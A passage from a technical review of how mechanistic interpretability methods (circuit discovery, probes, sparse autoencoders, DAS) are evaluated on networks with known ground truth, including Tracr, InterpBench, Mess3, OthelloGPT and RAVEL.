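*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler of the same name that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the internal computation is known too. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some instructions transform the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. Others select certain positions and average their values, as an attention head does.

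One of their programs computes, at every position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions.

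Tracr identifies which variables depend on which and lists the values each can take. It translates each instruction into an MLP or attention head from a library of hand-designed parts, then arranges these parts in layers so that every variable is computed before another part uses it. Each variable gets its own entries in the residual stream. Finally, Tracr writes out the weight matrices.

The residual stream of the compiled network has 14 entries. Twelve hold the input, including the identity and position of each token, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. On the input "x a c x", the network fills them in as follows:

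| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x, written by the first MLP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs, written by the second attention layer | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first attention layer and the second MLP do nothing. They exist only because the architecture always alternates the two types of layer.

This small network has exact answers for testing several methods. The output layer reads only frac_prevs, so the first MLP has a direct effect of zero, but removing that MLP makes every output zero. A correct attribution method should therefore give it no direct credit, and a correct patching experiment should show that it is essential.

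The network can also test probes against a known answer. A probe for "this token is an x" works perfectly even before the first MLP runs, because one of the input entries already holds that fact. After the MLP, a probe could use the input entry, the is_x entry or a mixture of the two. The second attention layer averages only the is_x values, so deleting the input entry at that point would not change the output. A probe that relied on the input entry would therefore be perfectly accurate while reading information that no later part of the network uses.

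### Why compiled weights look artificial

Unlike trained networks, Tracr's compiled networks store each variable on its own axis. Tracr also reserves a variable's entries throughout the network, even in layers that don't need them, and its attention heads either select a position or ignore it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that compiled networks often have more layers than they need and unusually wide residual streams.

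A method could exploit the tidiness of a compiled network by reading the algorithm from one entry of the activation vector at a time, which would rarely work in a trained network. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement.

They tried to make the networks more realistic by learning a projection that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with all other weights fixed. The program above worked as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. But a compressed network for sorting numbers reached almost perfect accuracy while its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original ones. The original network used a separate entry for each possible target position, and the compressed version seems to have stored the position as a single quantity. So even this limited training changed the computation enough that the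 compiler's labels no longer described it exactly.

### Training a network to follow a chosen circuit

In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary small transformers with a loss that made them follow a chosen circuit. Their InterpBench benchmark contains 86 such networks. 85 of the circuits come from compiled programs, and the last is a simplified version of one that other researchers had found in GPT-2.

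The method builds on interchange intervention training, which *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced. The researcher matches each variable in the algorithm to a component of the network and picks two inputs, a base and a source. The algorithm runs on the base, except that one variable takes the value it would have had on the source. The network also runs on the base, with the matching component set to the value it has on the source. Training penalises any difference between the two outputs.

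This leaves a loophole, because training never intervenes on the components without a match. Take an algorithm that computes 3x + 2, and a network that adds up the outputs of three components:

output = (3x + 2) + x − x

Only the first component corresponds to anything in the algorithm. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 4, swapping that component gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as the algorithm requires. The network passes every such test and also gives correct answers when nothing is swapped. But swapping only the second component gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 instead of 5, so a component outside the circuit affects the output.

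Gupta and colleagues closed this loophole with a strictness loss. It swaps an unmatched component and penalises the network if the output moves away from the correct answer for the base. The full loss is

loss = behaviour + interchange + s × strictness

where the behaviour term covers ordinary answers and s was between 0.4 and 10 for the 16 main models. Training continued until these models passed every interchange and strictness test on validation data. Without the strictness term, many components outside the circuit had large effects on the output. With it, they had little or none, and the weights were distributed much like those of a normally trained network.

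The strictness loss still allows two kinds of influence from outside the circuit. An unmatched component can add a constant to the residual stream, because swapping a constant for an identical one changes nothing. Gupta and colleagues found signs of this when replacing the activations of components outside the circuit with zeros affected the output. The loss, as they write it, also swaps only one unmatched component at a time, so it would not penalise two components that can each compensate for the other.

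Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, applied the recipe to 30 more programs, and 21 of the resulting networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour. They also examined 84 of the original models and found that one was defective and 48 had the same circuits as eight others. An average over the whole benchmark therefore counts some circuits many times.

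### How circuit-discovery methods scored

In 2024, Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on the 16 main models. They scored each method by its AUROC for distinguishing the true circuit's connections from the rest. ACDC, which patches connections one at a time and removes those with little effect, did best, though EAP-IG, a gradient method, was statistically indistinguishable from it. A randomly chosen ACDC score beat a randomly chosen score for node-wise Subnetwork Probing about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, based mainly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had not established which of these two methods was better.

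In August 2026, Tan and colleagues reran the five methods on 16 networks, 15 of them from InterpBench. The table gives the median precision and recall when each method could keep no more connections than the true circuit has.

| Method | How it chooses connections | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Patches each one and removes it if the output hardly changes | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| EAP | Estimates the effect of patching from one gradient | 0.60 | 0.59 |
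| EAP-IG | Averages gradients along a path between two inputs | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Subnetwork Probing, by connection | Learns which ones to keep by gradient descent | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Subnetwork Probing, by component | Does the same for whole components | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Even the best methods missed about four in ten of the true connections, in tiny networks that each perform one task. The leading methods' AUROC scores look much better, with medians around 0.95. The median network in this test had 262 connections, and the median circuit contained 5.7% of them, which would be about 15. With an AUROC of 0.95, a typical true connection would rank below about 12 of the 247 false ones, enough to push many true connections out of the top 15.

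The ranking of the methods also depends on the scoring. EAP-IG had the highest median AUROC when Tan and colleagues compared circuits at ten fixed sizes, but ACDC had the highest when they used every available threshold. Plain EAP did poorly in 2024 but came close to EAP-IG in the table.

Explaining a circuit requires finding its components and saying what each one does. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested language models on the second step. They labelled 163 components from 84 InterpBench circuits with one of five roles, then let the models run experiments on each component. The best model at identifying roles got 79% right. For comparison, always guessing the most common role would score 44%, because 72 of the 163 components have it. The best model at describing whole tasks got 83% right,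 but no model scored above 0.59 out of 1 on written descriptions of the components. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, which date from early 2026.

### Whether the training favours some methods

A network trained to match a circuit may suit some methods for reasons unrelated to how well they work on ordinary networks. For example, Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because training had continued until every test was perfect. This could explain why EAP and Subnetwork Probing did badly. Small gradients don't affect ACDC because it patches activations directly, much as the training procedure did.

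A method that fails on InterpBench because of tiny gradients might do better on a network with larger ones. This weakens the InterpBench paper's argument that a method which fails on the benchmark will also fail on large language models. Success on InterpBench also gives little assurance that a method will work on those models, because each network runs a single algorithm and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that also covers ordinary language models, describes the tasks as relatively simple.

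Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, used regression to predict each component's activations from those of earlier components and kept the strongest links, without intervening on the model. On 17 InterpBench networks, their method got an average of 3.16 connections wrong, compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.61 for EAP. Most of the errors from all three methods were missed connections.

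Yin and colleagues present this as equal accuracy at a third of EAP-IG's running time. But correlation should work unusually well in these networks. Its usual weakness is that it picks up information that a network contains but doesn't use. According to Gupta and colleagues, the strictness loss makes components outside the circuit constant across the task's inputs, and a constant can't correlate with anything. If so, InterpBench contains little of the unused information that would mislead a purely correlational method. A fairer test would add components that track a real property of the input that no later layer uses.

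### Testing the score that stands in for a known circuit

In an ordinary network, researchers judge a circuit by its faithfulness. They replace the activations outside the circuit and measure how closely the output matches that of the intact network. They can test this score itself on networks whose circuits are known.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, took ten InterpBench circuits and made variants of the same size by swapping some of their connections for others. They then checked whether the better circuit in each pair had the higher faithfulness score. They counted a circuit as better if its answers matched the intact network's more often on new prompts when activations outside the circuit were taken from other prompts.

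When the faithfulness score also used activations from other prompts, it was good at identifying the known circuit. In pairs that included the known circuit, the score ranked the worse circuit higher at most 9.3% of the time on any task, and the average loss in those cases was at most 0.34 percentage points. It was less reliable for comparing two variants, with an error rate of up to 16.3%.

Replacing the activations outside the circuit with zeros produced far worse results. On one task, the worse circuit got the better score in 72% of the pairs that included the known circuit, and the better-scoring circuit matched the intact network 61 percentage points less often on average. With average activations instead of zeros, the worse circuit never got the better score in these pairs.

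The constants that strict training permits would explain this difference. Replacing a constant with its average leaves it unchanged, while replacing it with zero removes something the circuit was trained to work with. The very high error rates therefore partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues trained the networks and may not carry over to other models.

Geng and colleagues give a more general explanation, which is that replacing activations outside a circuit disturbs its surroundings and may favour whichever circuit tolerates this best. They collected 100 cases in which the worse of two circuits scored higher, half from InterpBench and half from pretrained language models, and restored some of the original activations outside both circuits. In 96 cases, they found a set of activations that reversed the ranking when restored. They tried up to 50 sets per case, so chance may have helped, although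 each successful set also had to work on new prompts. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how easily it can reverse any close ranking. Their measure of which circuit is better also replaces outside activations, so it is subject to the same disturbance.

### More than one correct circuit

A method may also return a circuit that differs from the known one and still be right. If two attention heads write the same fact and a later layer needs only one copy, then two circuits, each with a different head, would reproduce the behaviour equally well.

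*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that this ambiguity affects every level of an explanation. In its experiments, several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit allowed several interpretations of what its parts do. Several algorithms passed every interchange test on the same network, and one algorithm could match several subspaces of the activations. A perfect score on the interchange tests therefore shows that the chosen algorithm is a correct description of an InterpBench network, but not that it is the only correct one.

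In Geng and colleagues' experiments, EAP-IG returned 25 to 30 different circuits for each of the ten InterpBench tasks, all the same size as the known circuit. On every task, these circuits on average matched the intact network's answers at least 99.7% of the time and did at least as well as the known circuit. Some of the variety is probably trivial. The known circuits keep every outgoing connection of their components, including connections that do nothing, and circuits that differ only in those idle connections are the same explanation.

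Keeping those extra connections can also make a circuit look better than it is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that if an evaluation preserves every outgoing connection of the chosen components, the circuit may work through connections that the discovery method never identified.

Two methods can recover known connections about equally well but differ in how closely their circuits reproduce the intact network's behaviour. Tan and colleagues trained a neural network on known circuits to predict which connections belong to a new circuit. Their network found the true connections about as precisely as connection-wise Subnetwork Probing, with an average precision of 0.49 compared with 0.51. But its circuits fell short of the intact network's behaviour by an average of 0.18 across circuit sizes, on a scale where 0 is perfect, compared with 0.05 for Subnetwork Probing.

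The description of a network's computation also depends on the coordinates used. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) illustrates this with a network that detects the letter A followed by B. If one coordinate stands for "AB detected", the output is a sum over coordinates. If the only coordinates are "previous letter is A" and "current letter is B", computing the output requires multiplying them. A method that looks for additive contributions would do well in the first set of coordinates but miss the interaction in the second, although the computation is the same.

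### What counts as the same circuit

Researchers often ask whether two networks solve a task with the same circuit. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) shows how much the answer can depend on details that papers rarely report. Sheng and Fu trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs. They know the proof rules exactly but not how the networks apply them, so the experiment tests comparisons between circuits, not whether a method recovers the true circuit.

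Sheng and Fu compared an ordinary network with one whose training had forced 75% of the weights to zero. For each, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the extracted circuit. The overlap between the lists, measured as shared heads divided by all heads on either list, was 0.67. This was not good evidence of a common mechanism, because many heads had tied scores and the software broke ties by taking heads in numerical order, which favoured the same heads in both networks. When they broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03.

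Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an overlap of 0.163, barely above the 0.155 expected by chance. A high overlap can be just as uninformative: two extractions from the same network overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77. Sheng and Fu recommend that every study report its extraction rule, its tie-breaking method and a random baseline.

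Other conclusions had better support. Some proofs in their data combine two rules, and the circuits for these proofs contained components that were missing from the circuits for either rule alone. Removing these extra components from the sparse network reduced accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher. This is evidence that the extra components help combine rules, whether or not another network uses the same ones.

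## Small trained models whose hidden state can be computed exactly

A circuit that someone writes or imposes may differ from what ordinary training produces. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small network normally on a task simple enough that they can calculate what an ideal solution would need to track, such as the pieces on a board. They can then check whether a probe finds that information in the network, and whether changing it there changes the output by the right amount.

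The calculation shows only what an ideal network would track, and a trained network may track an approximation or something else that gives nearly the same outputs.

### A hidden state and the belief about it

Several of these tests use Mess3, a hidden Markov model, which moves randomly between states an observer can't see and emits a symbol at each step. The version Emneby and colleagues used has three states. At each step, it stays in its current state with probability 0.90 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits A, B or C, with probability 0.85 for the letter assigned to the state it is now in and 0.075 for each of the other letters.

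The best way to predict the next letter is to track the belief b, which gives the probability of each hidden state after the letters so far. For each state i, the update is

p_i = 0.90 b_i + 0.05 (1 − b_i)

new b_i = p_i × (probability that state i emits the observed letter) / total

The first line accounts for a possible move, and dividing by the total makes the beliefs sum to 1. Starting from equal beliefs, the letter A gives (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A raises the first belief to 0.97, while a B changes the beliefs to (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

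Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer to predict Mess3 sequences. The possible beliefs about the hidden state form a fractal when plotted in a triangle with one corner per state. Linear regression from the network's final activations to the exact beliefs reproduced this fractal, even on sequences left out of the fit. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, which suggests the fractal isn't an artifact of the method. They did not test whether the network uses the directions the regression found.

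### Reading the belief and steering it

Emneby and colleagues ran that test on the same network. They computed the exact belief for all 9,840 sequences of one to eight letters and saved the activation at the final normalisation, just before the output matrix. They then found directions for the belief using regression without a penalty, ridge regression, and distributed alignment search (DAS).

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation of the activation space rather than a decoder, and swaps two of the rotated coordinates between runs on two sequences. Training adjusts the rotation until the output after the swap matches the prediction implied by the belief state for the second sequence.

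Steering with a probe meant picking a target belief and adding the smallest change to the activation that made the probe output that target. The network's next-letter probabilities were then compared with the ones the target belief implies. Steering started near each corner of the triangle and aimed at 496 evenly spaced beliefs. Both losses in the table are mean squared errors. The angle is the larger of the two angles between a method's plane and the DAS plane.

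| Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the directions | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised probe | 9.46 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.214 | 1.16 × 10⁻⁸ | 89.8° |
| Ridge probe | 3.99 × 10⁻³ | 1.95 × 10⁻³ | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| DAS | 3.21 × 10⁻³ | 1.88 × 10⁻³ | 9.72 | 0° |

The unregularised probe decoded the belief with a typical error of only about 0.01, but steering with it had almost no effect. The ridge probe was much less accurate, but steering with it worked almost as well as steering with DAS, which was trained on interventions.

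The inert probe had a lower loss on held-out sequences (4.3 × 10⁻⁴) than the ridge probe (4.9 × 10⁻³). Researchers often choose the penalty by held-out accuracy, which here would have favoured the inert probe even though it could not be used to steer the model.

A probe fitted without a penalty can read the hidden state accurately even when nearly all its weight lies on directions along which the activations hardly vary (see the theory section). Steering with it fails because the smallest change to the activations that shifts the reading is mostly along those directions. Based on the variance in the table, such a change is only a few ten-thousandths of a unit long, while activations typically vary by about 2 units along the ridge probe's directions.

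One direction, with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, holds 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. This is probably the direction in which the normalisation leaves only rounding error when it subtracts the average of the vector's entries. Dropping it wouldn't fix the probe, because most of the remaining weight also lies on directions with very low variance. Emneby and colleagues used DAS to search the seven components with the most weight and found nothing that affected the output.

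The data include every sequence, so sampling noise can't explain why the quiet directions correlate with the belief. Emneby and colleagues leave the reason open. It may be that the output layer works with logarithms. This layer turns the final vector into scores whose exponentials are proportional to the predicted probabilities. The directions that matter for the output therefore hold the logarithms of the next-letter probabilities, while the belief is a linear function of the probabilities themselves. A linear readout from those directions gives a bent copy of the triangle, as the ridge probe and DAS both did. The unregularised probe could straighten it with small corrections from quiet directions.

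This network also has a known readout, much like a reward head. The differences between the output matrix's rows for A, B and C span a plane, and moving the normalised vector perpendicular to that plane can't change the prediction. A researcher could compare all three methods with this plane instead of using DAS as the reference.

### Birth years in Llama-2-7B

Emneby and colleagues repeated the comparison on a language model, Llama-2-7B. They gave it 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", each about a person born between 1900 and 1999, and computed the expected decade from the probabilities of the next digit. For example, if the model assigns 50% probability each to the digits 2 and 4, the expected decade is 3. The probes predicted the person's true birth year from the layer 8 activation at the end of the name.

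The intervention uses two people, such as one born in the 1920s and one born in the 1980s. It replaces the component of the first person's activation along a direction with the second person's and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model uses that direction for birth year, the expected decade should move from 2 towards 8. The intervention loss is the squared difference between the expected decade and the second person's decade. The probe loss uses birth years rescaled to a variance of 1.

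| Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge probe | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

The unregularised probe again had no effect, since its loss of 13.7 was the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe roughly halved the loss, but the expected decade was still typically off by 2.7 decades, presumably in part because the model hasn't learned some of the birth years. The DAS direction steered best, but a readout from it explained only about 31% of the variance in birth year, compared with 75% for the ridge probe.

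The unregularised probe's overfitting was visible on held-out data. On an 80/20 split, its loss was 0.05 on the training names and 0.38 on the held-out names, while the ridge probe's was 0.27 and 0.28. With 8,000 examples and 4,096 dimensions, much of what the unregularised probe fitted was noise that didn't recur in new data.

The ridge probe gave little weight to the activations' largest component, which has a variance of 25,570, so it did not simply follow the directions that vary most. Too large a penalty turned the probe away from the DAS direction again.

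These results come from one language model and, like the proof, cover only numerical targets. Emneby and colleagues also chose the ridge penalty by intervention loss, so the study doesn't show that a researcher without intervention data would find a good one. They reported the loss on the same data, but choosing among about a dozen candidates is unlikely to explain a result this large. In a reward model, a researcher could choose the penalty by comparing each candidate with the known head.

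### Whether the network really uses the belief

Even successful steering doesn't prove that the Mess3 network represents beliefs about hidden states. With the numbers above, the probability that the next letter is state i's own letter is

P(letter i) = 0.659 b_i + 0.114

The next-letter probabilities are therefore a scaled-down copy of the beliefs. A network that represented only these probabilities would give the same probe results, and steering would work equally well. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that no linear probe can distinguish the beliefs from the next-letter probabilities in Mess3.

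Other processes can separate beliefs from next-bit probabilities. One that Shai and colleagues used emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. After the first bit, the next is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but an ideal predictor still has to remember what the first bit was to predict the third. Distances between activations in their network matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-bit probabilities (R² = 0.31). Shai and colleagues had to combine all the layers to find the full set of beliefs, because the last layer can discard information that isn't needed for the next prediction.

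Balcells and colleagues extended the test to six open language models that had not trained on these processes. They prompted the models with 20,000 symbols from each of 40 hidden Markov models. Regression on the activations recovered the beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, it recovered them better than they could be recovered from the exact next-symbol probabilities. To steer the models, they fitted the reverse regression, from beliefs to activations. This gives activation patterns instead of probe weights, so it avoids large weights on directions in which the activations vary little. Pushing activations to a new belief moved the predictions towards those implied by that belief, while pushing them to a random belief did not.

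But these models predicted less well than an ideal observer. For most processes, the largest Qwen model tested did about as well as a predictor that remembers only the last three to five symbols. The regression also gave a fairly high R² on sequences where each symbol depended on at most the one before it. So a good fit to the exact belief may partly reflect simpler information about recent symbols.

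The ideal calculation can also differ from what the network does at intermediate steps. Bayes' rule updates the belief one letter at a time, but an attention layer processes all the earlier letters at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that attention in a one-layer Mess3 network adds a separate correction for each letter:

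estimate = average belief + Σ (belief given that letter alone − average belief)

The corrections shrink with distance. For the sequence A, B in the version above, adding them gives (0.51, 0.63, −0.14) instead of the correct (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The negative number can't be a probability, so the estimate is only an intermediate quantity. In the trained network, the activations after attention formed a fractal of these additive estimates, and the MLP turned it into something close to the true beliefs. A researcher who probed for exact beliefs right after attention would be looking for a quantity the network had not yet computed.

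Nobody can compute the correct belief for ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for similar shapes in language models and notes that no ground-truth labels exist to confirm what the shapes represent.

### Information that the measured answer doesn't need

A network may use only some of a task's computable variables to produce the answers that researchers score. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on balanced brackets such as ([{}]). The correct closing bracket depends on which open bracket came last. Researchers can also compute the depth (the number of brackets still open) and the distance between brackets in the nesting structure.

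Probes recovered all three. Removing the probe's directions for depth or distance hardly changed accuracy on closing brackets. Blocking the second layer's attention to the last open bracket lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points on the harder tasks, compared with 1.4 points for blocking attention to a random position.

This is strong evidence for how the network finds the matching bracket, but weaker evidence that it doesn't use depth. The accuracy score covers only closing brackets, whereas an ideal predictor also needs depth to determine when the string has reached maximum nesting and can't open another bracket. Sharma and colleagues also fitted the depth and distance probes after the second layer. If they removed the directions there too, they did so after attention had already found the matching bracket. Their other interventions suggest that these directions do help determine where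 the second layer attends.

### Othello and chess

Board games provide many more known variables. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer that learned to predict legal moves from 20 million randomly generated games of Othello. It receives only the list of moves, but those moves determine what is on each square.

In Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, the researchers used this network and a similar one for chess to test SAEs. They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways. Coverage takes each property, such as "there is a knight on f3", finds the latent that detects it best, and averages the F1 scores. Reconstruction uses only latents that are right at least 95% of the time when active, and measures how much of the board they recover together. These were the best scores:

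| Score | SAE on a random network | SAE on the trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The SAEs held most of the information about the board but rarely had a single latent for a given piece on a given square. For instance, a latent for a common arrangement of a knight and several other pieces would help reconstruction but score poorly on coverage, because it would miss every other position with the knight on that square. The linear probes did better partly because they were trained on the labels.

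The Othello coverage score is less impressive than it looks. On average, a given square holds a disc of a given colour in about a quarter of positions, so a latent that was always active would have an F1 of about 0.4. Most chess properties are much rarer, so a coverage of 0.48 is harder to reach by chance in chess.

Even so, the tests were more informative than older ones. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents scored equally well on the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction, but the larger ones recovered more of the board. Karvonen and colleagues note that they chose the properties themselves, so an SAE gets no credit for a real feature they left out.

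The choice of variable also matters for probes. These networks typically represent pieces as "mine" or "theirs" relative to the player about to move, not as white or black. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "theirs" on white's turn, so no single direction gives its colour on both players' turns. A linear probe for colour could therefore fail even though the network represents the whole board. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by using only positions where white was about to move.

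*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether the network has more than one copy of the board. It fitted probes with 99.4% accuracy, deleted their directions, and fitted new ones. The new probes were right only 33% of the time, which the paper takes as chance for three possible contents of a square and as proof that the representation is unique. But nearly half the squares are empty on average, so always answering "empty" should beat 33% unless the test balanced the three classes. The result is also worth checking because deleting a probe's directions often leaves readable information behind, as the theory section showed.

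Accurate probes don't guarantee that a network understands the game consistently either. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work by Vafa and colleagues on a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games. The model could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another, even though both openings led to the same board. Replacing a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones made it produce mostly invalid games.

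Cao and colleagues studied the version trained on random games. The probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% near the end of a game, so it tracks the board or applies the rules imperfectly at that stage. They tried to detect illegal moves from the size of the change in activations between moves, and reached an AUROC of 0.68. The same method applied to SAE latents reached about 0.75 with the best of eight SAE types. They did not test whether changing the activations would cause or prevent an illegal move.

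### Mazes and unstable directions

Two networks that solve the same task may also encode the same variable differently. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, trained transformers on mazes described as lists of connections between cells. In one network, each connection had its own SAE latent. In another, which encoded the order of tokens differently, each connection was represented by two latents, one specific to it and one shared by all connections.

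Switching on a latent could make a network plan a route through a connection that wasn't in the maze. In the network with the two-part code, this worked 35% of the time. Spies and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts to steer such networks with a single probe direction failed because they also disturbed the shared latent. Switching latents off worked less well than switching them on, so a test that only removes features could underestimate their role.

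*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) fitted probes to a 27-million-parameter network that solves mazes by repeatedly updating two internal states, one slow and one fast. The mazes had 900 cells, and Rodrigues and Kang could compute properties of each cell exactly. They fitted each probe five times on different data from the same network. The agreement columns give the average cosine between the resulting directions, which would be about 0.035 in magnitude for random directions.

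| Property of a cell | Accuracy, slow state | Agreement, slow state | Accuracy, fast state | Agreement, fast state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the shortest path | 98.6% | 0.77 | 98.9% | 0.84 |
| Corner on a path | 81.0% | 0.19 | 88.2% | 0.81 |
| Junction | 77.8% | 0.07 | 86.1% | 0.70 |
| Within five steps of the goal | 84.9% | 0.06 | 89.8% | 0.34 |
| Within five steps of the start | 83.0% | 0.06 | 89.2% | 0.29 |
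| Dead end | 83.5% | 0.02 | 89.5% | 0.22 |

In the slow state, probes with accuracies of 78% to 85% pointed in almost unrelated directions each time they were refitted, so interpreting the direction from a single fit would mostly have meant interpreting noise. Refitting a probe on different data is a quick check that needs no ground truth, though the network may not use a direction even if it is stable.

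The accuracies may also mean little. At most 61 of the 900 cells can lie within five steps of the goal, so a probe that always answered "no" would be right at least 93% of the time. Unless Rodrigues and Kang balanced the examples, an accuracy of 84.9% is worse than always answering "no".

Rodrigues and Kang also deleted probe directions from the network and found that this had no more effect than deleting random directions. SAE latents seemed to matter more, but the 50 most active latents mattered no more than 50 random ones. They conclude that the network spreads its computation widely over its internal state.

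The SAE result is more simply explained by the SAE's reconstruction error, which the intervention also removed, as in some of the experiments on reward models. In a version of the network trained with a different method, deleting the top latents lowered accuracy on Sudoku by 29.64 points and deleting random ones lowered it by 29.63. In the main Sudoku SAE, nearly 90% of the latents were dead or active less than 0.1% of the time, so a random set of 50 would contain few that could affect accuracy. Two such different sets would be unlikely to lower accuracy by almost the same amount unless most of the drop came from the reconstruction error.

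## Language models, where interventions stand in for a known answer

Most of the probes that researchers want to use, such as detectors for deception, run on generative language models, which have no reward head. These models do supply one kind of exact readout. To score a token as the next word, a model multiplies the normalised final state by that token's row u of the output matrix. Researchers call the result a logit. The gap between two logits is

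logit(True) − logit(False) = (u_True − u_False) · norm(h_final) = log(P(True) / P(False))

A logit gap of 2 makes "True" about 7.4 times as likely as "False". So for any prompt that the model answers with one of these two words, u_True − u_False is a readout direction in the same sense as w_r.

Gemma 2 models squash each logit with a tanh function, which preserves the order of the logits but makes the gap between them slightly nonlinear. A model may also write "true" in lower case, so the probability of an answer can be a sum over several tokens, which no single vector gives exactly.

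The larger problem is that the direction determines which word the model writes, not whether the model represents a statement as true. If a user tells a model to lie and asks whether Paris is in France, a model that follows the instruction writes "False", but a good truth probe should still classify "Paris is in France" as true. The output matrix has no row for truthfulness or deception, so researchers use interventions as the reference. They count a direction as correct if changing the activation along it changes the output as expected for that concept.

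### RAVEL

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a benchmark. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. A method receives the activation at the last token of a name and must find the part that encodes one attribute, such as a city's continent.

To test the method, the experimenter runs "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces that part of the activation with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from Europe to Asia. The same replacement in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as French. The Cause score is the share of cases where the target attribute changes as intended, and the Isolation score is the share where the other attributes stay the same. The table gives the average of the two scores for Llama-2-7B at each method's best layer.

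| Method | Training signal | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole activation | None | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| SAE latents | Attribute labels, to choose the latents | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial linear probe | Attribute labels | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Mask over single neurons | Interventions | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS | Interventions | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| DAS trained for isolation as well | Interventions | 60.1% | 65.6% |

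The baseline for these figures is an intervention that does nothing. It has a Cause score of 0 and, if the model gets every question right, an Isolation score of 100%, for an average of 50%. The actual baseline was probably nearer 40%, because the best whole-activation swap at any layer scored only 40.5%, and a swap at the last layer also does nothing, since no later layer can carry the change from the name to the answer. If the baseline was 40%, SAE latents beat it by about 8 points and the best version of DAS beat it by 20 to 26.

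*PLOT* (2026) warns about the same weakness in other benchmarks. If the answer should stay the same in most test cases, a method that finds nothing can get a high average. *PLOT* therefore tests methods separately on cases where the answer should change and cases where it should not, and weights the two equally in its average.

DAS also has an advantage over SAEs because its training objective is almost the same as the test. The SAE intervention replaces the activation with an imperfect reconstruction, which puts SAEs at a further disadvantage. The ranking measures how good each method is at this kind of editing, which is only part of what people want from an SAE.

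The expected answers come from a list of facts about the world, which may not match how the model computes those facts. If the model works out a city's language from its country, changing Paris's country to Japan would also change its language, and the correct direction for "country" would lose points for isolation. Huang and colleagues found country and language hard to separate with all five of their supervised methods, which suggests that the model itself links them. They accept that a perfect score may be impossible, so nobody can tell how much of the missing 40% is due to the method.

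### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

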